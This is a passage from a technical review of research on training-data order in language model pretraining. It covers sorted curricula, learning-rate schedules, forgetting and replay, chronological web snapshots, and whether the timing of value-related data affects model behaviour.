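| 84B tokens | 30% | 13.2B | 32% | 1.5B |

The later models trained on more code but with much smaller updates. By the weighted measure, the larger share of code didn't make up for the later start, so a worse result isn't surprising even if the model was just as able to learn. The measure is crude because it leaves out forgetting, and it doesn't explain why 80% code did worse than 10% with the same late start. A sudden change to mostly code may disturb the model when too little training remains for it to recover. Liu and colleagues' mathematical argument doesn't establish whether the model had become less able to learn, because they assume that later updates have less effect and don't distinguish a loss of plasticity from a lower learning rate.

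They also compared a mixture containing 20% code from early in training with a switch to 100% code after 83 billion tokens. The switch provided about twice as many code tokens, but the 160-million-parameter model's final loss on Python was higher, at 2.219 compared with 2.134 for the 20% mixture. Keeping general text in the mixture probably helped, but the two runs differed in when code was introduced, its share of the data and the learning rate.

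If a plasticity window closed firmly in large models, they would learn less from any data added late, including documents meant to shape their values. A firm limit is unlikely, because the LLM-jp and PRISM models learned a great deal from selected data after pretraining had ended. A direct test would introduce code data at several points while the learning rate is constant, keep the total amount of code fixed, and give every model the same final learning-rate decay.

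## Sorted curricula compared with random order

A late stage changes the position of only a small part of the corpus. Researchers have also tried sorting the whole corpus by a score given to each document. A sorted run and a shuffled run can use exactly the same text, so comparing them should isolate the effect of order. Most published comparisons don't fully isolate it, usually because the score also separates one kind of source from another, or because the learning rate works better with one of the orders.

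### Scores, direction and pacing

A curriculum designer has to choose how to score each text, which direction to sort in, and a pacing function, which sets how fast training moves through the sorted texts. Difficulty scores include length, variety of vocabulary, and how badly a reference model predicts the text. Quality scores usually come from a small classifier that developers already use to filter web pages. A difficulty curriculum ends with the hardest text, which could be a physics paper or a page of garbled product codes, while a quality curriculum ends with the text rated highest in quality.

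The pacing function q(t) gives the position in the sorted list that training has reached after a fraction t of the run. Plain sorting has q(t) = t. Halfway through the run, training has reached the 71st percentile of the list with q(t) = √t, but only the 25th with q(t) = t².

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, divide a large pool of text into N groups of equal size, from easy to hard, and define pacing by the number of tokens taken from each group. If T is the total number of tokens, linear and quadratic pacing take

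t_i = T/N and t_i = T(i + 1)² / Σ(j + 1)²

from group i. With ten groups, quadratic pacing takes 24% of its tokens from the hardest group and under 1% from the easiest, whereas a random sample takes about 10% from each. A run with quadratic pacing therefore trains on different text from its baseline, as well as in a different order. Linear pacing keeps the proportions equal.

Sorted curricula are older than large language models. Jeffrey Elman reported in 1993 that a small network failed to learn an artificial grammar from complex sentences, but succeeded after training on simple ones first. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later found no such benefit in similar networks. In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularised the term "curriculum learning" and reported gains on image and language tasks. Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur compared thousands of orderings for image classifiers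 in 2020. On standard datasets, random order did as well as easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy, although easy-to-hard helped when training time was short or labels were noisy.

Early results for language models were also weak. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, cite an experiment by Wettig and colleagues in which sorting from low to high quality improved results by 0.6% and sorting from high to low by 0.5%. The most likely explanations for such similar gains are chance and a poor quality score.

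### Easy text first

Zhang and colleagues trained over 200 models, most with 0.5 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of English web text. They tried six measures of difficulty and compared the models' average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Plain sorting by five of the six measures put the model ahead of the shuffled baseline for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. Sorting by vocabulary diversity gave a best accuracy 1.8% above the baseline's, with 17.9% fewer updates. Sorting by length matched the baseline with 27.5% fewer updates.

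The paper's headline result is that curricula need 18–45% fewer updates to reach baseline performance. The 45% comes from runs that reached 99.5% of the baseline's best score. For the full score, the largest reduction was 41.7%, from a curriculum that sorted text by how well it compresses and went from easy to hard ten times. A large reduction in updates can also reflect a small difference in accuracy, because accuracy rises slowly late in a run. A model that is half a point ahead may have passed the baseline's best score thousands of updates earlier.

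Some sorted models peaked before the end of the run, so they may have done well only because they hadn't yet trained on the worst text. This seems to have happened with sorting by perplexity, a measure of how badly a reference model predicts a text, because the highest-scoring pages were often noise. To check, Zhang and colleagues took the text that three sorted models had used up to their best checkpoint, reshuffled it, and trained new models on it. The new models beat the ordinary baseline, so leaving out the hardest text helped by itself. They still did worse than the sorted models, which suggests that order helped too. The test slightly favours sorting, since the cut-off is the point where the sorted run happened to peak.

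By contrast, models trained on text sorted by Flesch Reading Ease, a readability formula, started below the baseline and improved steadily to the end, finishing 1.6% ahead with quadratic pacing. Easier text scores higher on this formula, and Zhang and colleagues describe sorting by ascending score. Unless they reversed the scale, these models trained on the hardest text first. That would explain the slow start and mean a hard-to-easy order did about as well as most of the easy-to-hard ones.

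The warm-up experiment is probably the most useful result for developers. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary diversity, then on 10 billion shuffled tokens. It finished 2.6% ahead of a model trained only on shuffled text. The lead was 3.5% when the shuffled phase started from the best checkpoint of the sorted phase and so skipped the end of the sorted data. Similar warm-ups improved a 1-billion-weight model by 2.1% to 3.2% and a 3-billion-weight model by 2.0%. After 100 billion tokens, a 0.5-billion-weight model was still about 3.1 points ahead.

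The training settings may help explain the surprisingly lasting effect of the first tenth of the run. The learning rate was low, at 0.0002, and never decayed. With a weight decay of 0.1, the averaging formula for AdamW implies that an update from the end of the warm-up would keep about a fifth of its original share of the weights at 100 billion tokens. At a higher learning rate, it would fade much sooner.

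The measurements are also fairly noisy. A shuffled model of this size scored 19% on ARC-Challenge and 18% on OpenBookQA, where guessing would give about 25%, and 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing would give 50%. Three of the eight benchmarks are therefore poor measures of what the model has learned. Zhang and colleagues repeated six of their most successful settings twice, and the gains held on average. Those averages are probably a little too high, because they include the first runs, which were used to choose the six. None of the six was a warm-up or a plain sorted run.

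### Quality order and a falling learning rate

Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, which few developers of large models do. Luo and colleagues tested whether using a fixed rate matters. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text and sorted the documents by a quality classifier's score. The classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

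| Learning rate | Shuffled | Low to high quality | High to low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 |
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 |
| Plateau, then decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | — |
| Constant, last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 | — |

At a constant learning rate, sorting from low to high quality gained 1.6 points over shuffling. The gain fell to 0.6 points with a cosine schedule and disappeared with a plateau followed by decay. The best shuffled model beat the sorted model trained at a constant rate by 1.2 points. A constant rate suits shuffled data badly, and switching to a better schedule would have helped more than sorting did. The same could be true of Zhang and colleagues' gains, because they had no baseline with a decaying rate.

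Luo and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting each batch's gradient g into an average direction and noise:

update = −η(E[g] + ε)

Lowering the learning rate η reduces the noise ε, which is why decay helps, but it equally reduces the useful part of the update. With shuffled data, this does little harm, because the model has already trained on text of every quality at a high rate. In a sorted run, the best text appears only when the rate is lowest. Under the cosine schedule used in the experiments, the last tenth of training accounts for only about 0.2% of the sum of the learning rates, compared with 10% under a constant schedule.

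They also built a simple mathematical model of the problem. A weight with two coordinates starts at distance L from the best value, and each of M training examples pulls it towards a point. In the first coordinate, the points move steadily closer to the best value as the examples improve. In the second they are random, anywhere between −L and L. If the learning rate decays over the last T₀ examples in the way the model assumes, the final weight is roughly the plain average of those examples, and its squared distance from the best value is about

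(T₀/2M)²L² + L²/(3T₀)

The first term is the error from averaging in older and worse examples. The second is leftover noise, which a longer decay reduces. The total is smallest when T₀ is close to M^(2/3). With a million examples, a decay over the last 10,000 leaves an error of about 0.00006L², while a decay over the last 100,000 leaves 0.0025L², about forty times as much. Averaging recent weights at a constant learning rate has about the same effect as the shorter decay.

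The model shows why sorted data should favour a short decay, but it exaggerates the value of sorting. In the model, shuffled data would leave an error of about 0.25L², a hundred times the error for sorted data with the long decay. Luo and colleagues describe both errors as proportional to L², which is true but leaves out this difference in size. In their experiments, sorted and shuffled data did about equally well with a decay of this kind. The model probably exaggerates the benefit because it assumes that the last example is exactly right in the first coordinate.

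Sorted data had an advantage when the learning rate decayed only to about a third of its peak, or when the rate stayed constant and the last six checkpoints were averaged. Averaging cancels some of the noise without shrinking the updates on the best text. The averaged model scored 50.95, only 0.4 points above the best shuffled model. The table has one score per setting, and two shuffled runs could easily differ by that much.

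The gains were larger when the corpus varied more in quality. Luo and colleagues imitated a mid-training stage by training on 29 billion tokens of web text without a quality filter, then 5 billion filtered tokens. The baseline, which shuffled the data within each phase and used a normal learning-rate decay, scored 47.49. Sorting within each phase, with a constant learning rate and checkpoint averaging, raised the score to 48.69. Sorting only the second phase gave 47.45, so a developer who sorted only the filtered data at the end might gain nothing. Combining averaging with a moderate decay did best, beating the baseline by 1.64 points according to the abstract and 1.68 in the main text. If scores vary by half a point between runs, this gain is slightly larger than chance would be likely to produce, but it is also the best result from a search over several settings.

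Luo and colleagues also measured loss on the held-out documents with the highest quality scores. Sorting looked better on this test than on benchmarks, but the sorted model had trained on this kind of text last. When they sorted the training data by a different quality score, the sorted model finished with a higher loss on these documents than the shuffled one, even at a constant learning rate.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar conflict with a simpler change of data. Its developers raised the share of curated text over the last 10% of training. This gave the best result with a plateau-and-decay schedule, but with a cosine schedule it scored slightly below the unchanged mixture. They suspect that the model needs time to adapt to the new mixture and that the learning rate late in the cosine schedule is too low for this. That fits the code experiments of Bergsma and colleagues.

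### Folded and saw-tooth orders

A model trained on sorted data can forget the text it started with. Dai and colleagues measured this in a model with 160 million parameters trained on a billion tokens. The model quickly got better at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth of the data, then got worse in the second half of the run. To counter this, they used folding, which deals the sorted texts in turn into several piles and trains on one pile after another. Each pile runs from low to high scores, so the model keeps returning to easy text without seeing the same text twice.

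Folding creates a sudden drop in score wherever one pile ends and the next begins, and the gradient's size spiked there. A zigzag order avoids the drop by reversing every second pile. The team's preferred method, SAW, keeps the overall rise in score but uses the zigzag around chosen points in the middle. It can also include the short-window shuffling described earlier.

On a billion tokens, shuffled data scored 37.09, plain sorting 37.61 and SAW 38.78. A much simpler order scored nearly as high as SAW, at 38.28. It put the lowest-scoring tenth of the data first and the highest-scoring tenth last, and shuffled the data within each block. A similar order that left the lowest tenth mixed in with the rest scored only 37.53. Either putting the lowest tenth first matters a great deal, or the scores vary more than the ±0.08 that Dai and colleagues report for shuffled data.

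They then used the settings that had worked best in these small trials for larger runs of 50 billion tokens on two collections of educational and high-quality text. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model size | QuRatedPajama, shuffled | QuRatedPajama, SAW | FineWeb-Edu, shuffled | FineWeb-Edu, SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 39.83 | 41.51 | 40.52 | 43.10 |
| 470 million | 43.50 | 45.07 | 44.16 | 46.83 |
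| 1 billion | 45.96 | 46.59 | 46.83 | 48.06 |
| 1.7 billion | 47.28 | 48.42 | 47.72 | 50.11 |

SAW won all eight comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. If order made no difference, winning all eight would happen by chance about once in 256 attempts. Any single gain is harder to trust because the results have no error bars. The gains don't shrink steadily with model size, since the 1.7-billion-weight model gained more than the 1-billion-weight model on both collections. These results are the best evidence so far that a deliberate order can help beyond very small models.

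Dai and colleagues also extrapolate to the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, and predict a loss of 2.738 with SAW and 2.762 with shuffling. That model is over 200 times larger than any they trained, so a small error in the fitted curves would be enough to remove the difference of 0.024.

Luo and colleagues' tests of folding also show that a curriculum can look useful simply because the baseline has a poor learning rate. For a model with 0.5 billion weights at a peak learning rate of 0.0001, folding raised the average score from 38.75 with shuffled data to 39.22. At a peak of 0.003, shuffled data scored 45.13 and folding 44.77. The higher learning rate improved the shuffled score by more than six points and removed the benefit of folding.

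Researchers have also sorted data by influence, which estimates how much training on one text changes a model's predictions on others. One common estimate multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the two texts' gradients, and is positive if an update on one would lower the loss on the other. In 2025, Loris Schoenegger and colleagues used influence scores to order a small corpus and reported benchmark gains of over 10 percentage points compared with random order, far more than any gain from sorting by readability or length. But computing influence requires a trained model, so the method also uses the compute needed to train that first model. Training on a small corpus also usually means many passes over the same text, so the result, like that of LeDoux's experiment, may not carry over to large runs.

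### Sorting by difficulty also sorts by source

Elgaar and Amiri ran much longer experiments on small models. They trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, in random order and in three sorted orders. They scored each training sequence by the average age at which people learn its words, by how common the words are, and by verb variation:

verb variation = number of different verbs / √(total number of verbs)

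For a model with 1 billion parameters, the experiments compared only random order and sorting by verb variation. All the runs used the same sequences and training settings.

The three scores had correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 with the models' loss, so they reflect how hard a text is to predict. But much of this correlation comes from differences between sources. Code from GitHub has a low loss and low scores on all three measures, partly because the scoring software gives zero to words missing from its English word lists. Medical abstracts and patents get especially high age scores because of their technical vocabulary. The top of each ranking also contains a lot of junk. Elgaar and Amiri found insurance keywords at the top for age, long runs of the letter A for word frequency, and Spanish verb lists for verb variation.

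A model in one of these runs therefore trains first on a lot of code, then on ordinary prose, and finally on some very odd pages. If it does better than a model trained on shuffled data, the reason could be that difficulty rose or that code came first. Elgaar and Amiri suggest sorting within each source while keeping the mixture of sources constant, which would separate the two explanations. Many other difficulty scores probably have the same problem, since length and vocabulary also differ between forums, code and academic papers.

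The order did affect the smallest models. For models of up to 70 million weights, Elgaar and Amiri often found higher gradient noise in random order. Their measure compares the variation between batch gradients with the size of the average gradient:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the batch gradients around it. Models of up to 160 million weights trained in random order also started to deteriorate late in training, as a few directions came to dominate their output layer. This did not happen in the sorted runs. By 410 million weights the order made little difference, and its effects were also smaller in the 1-billion-weight comparison.

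Sorting helped some individual skills and hurt others, sometimes depending on model size. On one kind of question beginning with words like "who" or "what", sorting by verb variation raised the smallest model's accuracy from 42% to 55%, but left the 410-million-weight model 1.5 points below random order. Sorting by word frequency lowered the smallest model's accuracy on phrases like "at most" from 62% to 36%, but put the 410-million-weight model 3.5 points above random order. Elgaar and Amiri picked these tests because they showed large differences, so chance probably accounts for some of the effect. When they reversed the verb order for one 31-million-weight model, it lost its late accuracy advantage over the shuffled model. The direction of sorting therefore seems to matter, although reversing it also reverses the sequence of sources.

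To see whether order changes the general course of learning, they recorded 14 measurements of the weights and layers at successive checkpoints. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides the record into a small number of phases. With five phases, the sorted and shuffled runs went through the same sequence but spent different amounts of time in each. They fitted the model only to runs with 14 million weights, and to all the orders together, which makes shared phases easier to find. The result agrees with what van der Wal and colleagues found across random seeds, but it doesn't establish that large models go through the same phases in every order.

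### The implicit curriculum

Even when text arrives in random order, a model learns some things long before others. Every batch contains both easy and hard material, but once a model predicts common word endings well, they contribute little to the gradient, and the remaining errors have more influence on the updates. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, call this an implicit curriculum. They hypothesize that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them.

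One study tested ten public models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 53 simple tasks and 38 combined ones. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", and a combined task to turn it into "RUNNING". For each model, the study ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint to reach 80% accuracy, within the first trillion training tokens. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The models learned copying early, followed by changing letter case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic late.

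The data mixture seems to make fairly little difference to this order. Amber and Crystal come from the same project and have the same number of weights, but Amber trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on much more code. Their rankings still had a correlation of 0.87. The order of combined tasks was less regular. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task came no earlier than either of its component tasks, but in the other 22 it came before at least one.

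The result depends heavily on what counts as learning a task. If the threshold is half or 80% of the model's own best score, the average correlation drops to about 0.5, and for some pairs it is close to zero. Liu and colleagues argue that the fixed threshold is better because a weak model can reach 80% of a very poor best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the fixed threshold also has a problem. Tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place, so two models can have similar rankings partly because they fail at the same tasks. The correlation then reflects which tasks are hard as much as when models learn them.

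None of these models trained on sorted text, so the results can't show whether a developer could change the order in which models learn skills. A direct test could, for example, withhold simple arithmetic until after multi-step problems and check which skill the model learned first. The implicit curriculum may explain why sorting often adds so little. A shuffled run mixes easy and hard examples throughout, so the model can learn from the hard ones once it is able to, and developers don't have to guess in advance which examples are hard.

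### Longer runs

Most of these experiments are short for the size of the model. The main runs by Zhang and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues used about 20 tokens per weight, while the smaller Olmo 3 model trained on about 850. An advantage that appears early and then narrows, as it did with plain sorting, could disappear long before such a run ends. Elgaar and Amiri trained a 410-million-weight model on over 700 tokens per weight, and the results barely differed between orders. But Dai and colleagues' smallest model trained on more than 300 tokens per weight and still gained about two points. The two studies used different scores, orders and corpora, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results. An experiment with several billion weights, a trillion or more tokens and a well-tuned shuffled baseline would be a much better guide to frontier training.

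Scoring the text costs little. Zhang and colleagues put it at under two dollars for 10 billion tokens, compared with about 84 hours on an A100 GPU to train the model. The bigger disadvantage is that a sorted run is difficult to change once it has started. New data is hard to fit into a half-used sequence, and stopping early does more harm. When Ai2 cut short the main stage of its larger Olmo 3 model, the model missed a random 7% of the text, but it would have missed the best 7% if Ai2 had sorted the text from low to high quality.

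## What models remember of early and late data

Data order should matter more for facts than for average benchmark scores, especially when the facts change. If a 2019 page and a 2024 page name different coaches for the same basketball team, a model trained on both has to favour one coach or learn which coach goes with which year.

### How a fact fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured forgetting during pretraining itself. They resumed training from checkpoints of OLMo, an early Ai2 model, and inserted short passages about invented subjects, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. They then measured the log probability ℓ of key phrases after every update. It jumped after the model trained on a passage, peaked within 50 updates, and sank again as ordinary training went on. The share of the gain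 that remains t updates after the peak is

R(t) = [ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

and the measurements roughly followed

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

where the constant a sets the speed of forgetting. Every doubling of t therefore costs about the same share of the gain, so forgetting is fast at first and then slow. (The paper calls this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic.) The peak comes late because the optimiser spreads each gradient over several updates. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the same delay, with the loss on a batch reaching its lowest point about 25 updates after the model trained on it.

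Training on later text can make the Mars passage fade even if that text doesn't contradict it, because it changes the same weights. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trained models to recall web pages, found that forgetting depends on the learning rate summed over the later updates, whatever the batch size. This fits two results from Chang and colleagues. When they cut the batch size to a sixteenth, so that the same amount of text produced more updates, facts faded after far fewer tokens. Facts also faded more slowly at a late checkpoint, but only because the learning rate had fallen.

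Later facts of the same kind can also displace earlier ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on twenty facts, one after another. For some facts, the model then got every test question wrong, and 69% of those wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The earlier facts may still have been in the weights, with the later ones interfering with their recall. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) gives stronger evidence of this. A model's accuracy on old facts collapsed when it started learning about new people, then partly recovered while it was still learning about them. That would be hard to explain if the old facts had been erased.

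### Repetition and replay

Suppose a fact appears in 60 of a run's 600,000 batches, or about once every 10,000 updates. If some of the gain from one appearance lasts until the next, the gains add up. Otherwise, the model may never learn the fact, however long the run. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap over which gains still add up the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why models are bad at obscure facts. They estimated the threshold by extrapolating their forgetting curves, so its exact value is uncertain.

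In replay, a developer deliberately mixes earlier data into later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and reversing digits. Training on each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. When they mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated, it kept all four skills, so replay can work without the original data.

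Replay works less well when a model has little spare capacity. After Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English.

The largest test of replay over time is *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), which trained 3-billion-parameter models on 114 Common Crawl snapshots in date order, from May 2013 to July 2024. A quarter of the 440 billion tokens came from the first snapshot, and the rest was split equally among the later ones. The table compares three policies by the model's loss minus that of a model trained on all the months together, so lower is better.

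| Share of each month's training on new data | Web text from earlier months | Web text from the current month | Earlier maths questions and answers | Earlier PyTorch documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (no replay) | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.048 | −0.020 |
| Half | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| Equal shares for all months so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | −0.025 | 0.106 |

Replaying old data for half of each month's training removed most of the forgetting on general web text but made the model slightly worse on new text. Giving every month so far an equal share of the training data did worse on new text than half replay, because by the hundredth month only 1% of the data is new. On held-out web text, a model trained with half replay and a peak learning rate that fell from month to month roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less compute.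 It still trailed the last of those models by 1.3 points on a set of general tasks.

Whether forgetting does harm depends on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics, where the older snapshots were the most useful. Replay hurt performance on PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. It made less difference to facts on Wikipedia than to web text in general. Models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia facts years after training on that month's snapshot, probably because later snapshots contained the same facts. *When to Review* (2026) proposes replaying the examples that a model is about to forget, instead of a random sample.

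### Old text in new snapshots

A shuffled corpus doesn't give every year equal weight. *Dated Data* (2024) found that although RedPajama, an open training corpus, includes a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, because the web snapshots contain so many old copies. *RefinedGAW* (2026) found a similar build-up in snapshots of German academic websites, where new text fell from 92% of web-page tokens in February 2013 to 41% in June 2025. Some of that fall is automatic, because an archive has little to repeat when it starts.

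An event from 2015 can therefore appear in every snapshot for years, while an event from late 2024 has had little time to be written about. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) finds that models answer French trivia questions about history better than recent ones, and suggests repetition in stable sources as one explanation. But models recall old information less well when newer information has replaced it. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on superseded medical guidelines was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones.

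The web also changes in style and subject matter. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year of three web corpora. They measured how much worse each model predicted text from year t than a model trained on year t did:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where s is the training year. The gap grew steadily with the distance between the years, and was larger when the training year came first. Some of the change comes from the archive itself, which greatly expanded its list of websites in 2017. Thomas and colleagues didn't vary the order of training, but their results suggest that a run ending on recent text would suit the text a model meets after release.

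### Web snapshots in date order

Fabre and colleagues tested this in the Kairos experiment with two models that have 6 billion weights each and finished with nearly equal general scores. To compare the models' factual knowledge, the team built 7,167 questions whose answers changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. Most are about sports teams, awards and public offices. Each question names a year, and most of the wrong options are correct answers for other years. For example, the coach of the Charlotte Hornets was James Borrego in 2019 and Charles Lee in 2024. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%.

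The team tested the chronological model after each year of data, and each checkpoint did best on the year just before its cutoff. The final checkpoint, whose training data ended with 2025, scored 38.6% on questions about 2024, 32.4% on 2020 and 34.1% on 2018. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 but scored close to chance on 2024, even though it had trained on snapshots from that year. More training barely changed this pattern. Fabre and colleagues suggest that the shuffled model does better on older facts because the snapshots repeat them more often.

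The chronological model forgot less than its training settings suggest. Its weight decay was 0.025, and each year of data took about 75,000 updates. The 2025 data should account for nearly 80% of the final weights under the averaging formula for AdamW, and everything before 2024 for about 3%. Yet the model was nine points above chance on 2018. Old pages that survive in newer snapshots probably act as natural replay.

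The two corpora cover different years, which confounds the comparison more here than on general benchmarks. The 2025 snapshots probably cover 2024 very well, and the shuffled model, whose data stopped at 2024, wasn't trained on them. It is fairer to compare the shuffled model with the chronological checkpoint that also stopped at 2024. That checkpoint did best on 2023, a year on which the shuffled model was already getting worse. Within the single chronological run, the year with the best results also moved later as the cutoff did, which the confound can't explain. The direction of the effect is therefore convincing, but its size is uncertain, especially with only one run of each kind.

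Fabre and colleagues also tested why the chronological model lagged on general benchmarks for much of training. They took the checkpoint from the end of the 2021 data and ran its final learning-rate decay on 2024 data instead. Its score rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. They conclude that differences in quality between snapshots cause most of the lag. The result shows that the choice of snapshot matters, but the experiment changed only the last 30,000 updates of one checkpoint, so it can't establish how much of the lag comes from quality and how much from order.

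Two attempts to recover the older facts failed. Averaging the weights of the yearly checkpoints gave lower scores than the final checkpoint for every year from 2018 to 2025. Replaying 2020 pages in half of the final decay slightly improved multiple-choice answers about older years but worsened answers about 2021 to 2025. The replayed pages were selected for educational content, an unlikely source of sports results and awards, so replaying pages about the tested subjects would have been a fairer test.

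Other open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, also got worse on recent years, so a late stage chosen for mathematics and reasoning apparently doesn't make a model's knowledge of events more current.

### The same records in a different order

*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) removed the difference in data by using invented biographies. Its smallest models trained on biographies of 25,000 people, each with 1,000 records dated between 2000 and 2024. Some details, such as a person's employer, changed several times. One model trained on each person's records in date order and another on the same records shuffled, both for five passes.

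Let I be a person and an attribute, such as John's employer, Y the year and V the correct value. The part of the loss that concerns facts is the average over all records of

−log p(V | I, Y)

Reordering the records doesn't change this average for any given set of weights, so both models have the same global objective. But each update uses only a few records, and what helps on those depends on their order. Over a short window of training, the most that knowing the year can lower the loss is

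H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the value. In date order, John's next record nearly always names the same employer as the last one, so the year is worth at most 0.01 bits per record. In shuffled order the next record could come from any year, and the year is worth 0.69 bits. The shuffled model therefore learned to use dates and answered well about every period. The chronological model did well on whatever years it had just trained on and poorly on the rest, and this cycle repeated on every pass.

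The chronological models were easier to update afterwards. Zhao and Zhu trained a small add-on to the weights until a new answer became more likely than the old one. Across three model sizes, from 110 to 682 million weights, the chronological models needed 27% to 58% fewer updates than the shuffled ones. Zhao and Zhu predict the number of updates with

N ≈ D / (ηA‖g‖₁)

Here D is the initial gap in log probability between the old answer and the new one, η is the learning rate, ‖g‖₁ is the total size of the initial gradient, and A is a constant fitted to the data. The gap was often similar for the two kinds of model, but the gradient was 1.2 to 2.8 times larger in the chronological models. Predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.91.

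The chronological models also learned facts about entirely new people faster, so weaker memory of old answers doesn't fully explain their advantage. Zhao and Zhu kept most of the benefit when they shuffled the older records and put only the recent ones in date order. The resulting model remembered the past and still needed 16% to 44% fewer updates than a model trained on fully shuffled data.

Real web data should produce a less extreme contrast, because real snapshots contain many old pages, while in the biographies a 2005 record never appears among those from 2020. That may be why the chronological Kairos model kept much more of its older knowledge.

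### Traces of training order

A late training stage can change which year a model treats as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether they continued with "was" or with "is" or "will". A model's implied current year is the year at which the past tense stops being the more likely continuation. Between the first and second stages of pretraining, it moved from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 and from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-weight version. Year and tense counts in the two stages' data shifted in the same direction. Each second-stage run was only about 1% of the larger model's pretraining tokens, yet the new implied year persisted through post-training. *LLMLagBench* (2025) similarly finds several partial knowledge cutoffs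 in a single model, which it attributes to different phases of training.

Training order can also leave a trace that doesn't show in a model's answers. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model on six sets of questions about historical figures, one set after another. They replaced every name with a random string so the model couldn't draw on knowledge from pretraining. They then asked about each string in a new way and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In a suitable projection, the average activations for the six sets lay along a line in training order.

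A linear classifier identified from the activations whether a person came from the first or the last set, with more than 90% accuracy on people it hadn't been trained on. Accuracy fell to chance when the model had trained on all six sets mixed together from the start, when it had not been fine-tuned, or when the classifier's labels were scrambled. The effect remained when Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched the early and late examples on six activation statistics, such as overall size, and when they separately matched them on seven measures related to confidence.

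The signal mostly tracks recent exposure, since training on an old set again moved it to the "most recent" end of the line. But the classifier was still about 63% accurate after 30 further passes over all the data in mixed order, so recency can't be the whole explanation. A model trained in two stages could be fine-tuned further to output which stage a name came from, with 80% accuracy. The experiments didn't show that models use this information without such training. They also covered only fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion weights, so nobody yet knows whether the stages of a large pretraining run leave a similar trace.

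### From facts to behaviour

The recency effect is strongest when later text gives a new answer to the same question, such as who coaches a team, and the old answer stops appearing. This doesn't happen with many behavioural dispositions. Fiction, news and forum arguments include examples of honesty and deceit at every stage of training, so a late batch doesn't replace the earlier examples. The Kairos results are therefore weak evidence that the last documents in a run determine a model's character.

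OLMo 2's implied current year is a closer comparison, because the model also learns it from many sentences that never state it. A short late stage still moved that year by two years, perhaps because the stage's text consistently pointed to a later date. A late stage that consistently favoured one kind of conduct might have a similar effect, but this would need a direct test. Replay, including replay of safety data after post-training, might then help preserve that conduct, as it helps preserve facts.

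Models can partly recover facts they have forgotten. If dispositions behave the same way, a tendency that later training appears to have removed could still be in the weights, and further training on unrelated data might bring it back.

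## Whether the timing of value-related data changes behaviour

Some pretraining text bears on how a model should behave, such as accounts of AI systems acting honestly or explanations of why a request is harmful. Such text should work best near the end of a run if the recency effect applies to conduct as it does to facts, but near the start if a model's character forms early. Three experiments from 2026 varied the timing, with conflicting results. In one, a small amount at the very end worked almost as well as a much larger amount spread over the whole run. In another, only models that trained on the text throughout made safer choices in moral dilemmas. In the third, the best time to start including the text depended on how the model generated its answers.

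### Documents about well-behaved AI

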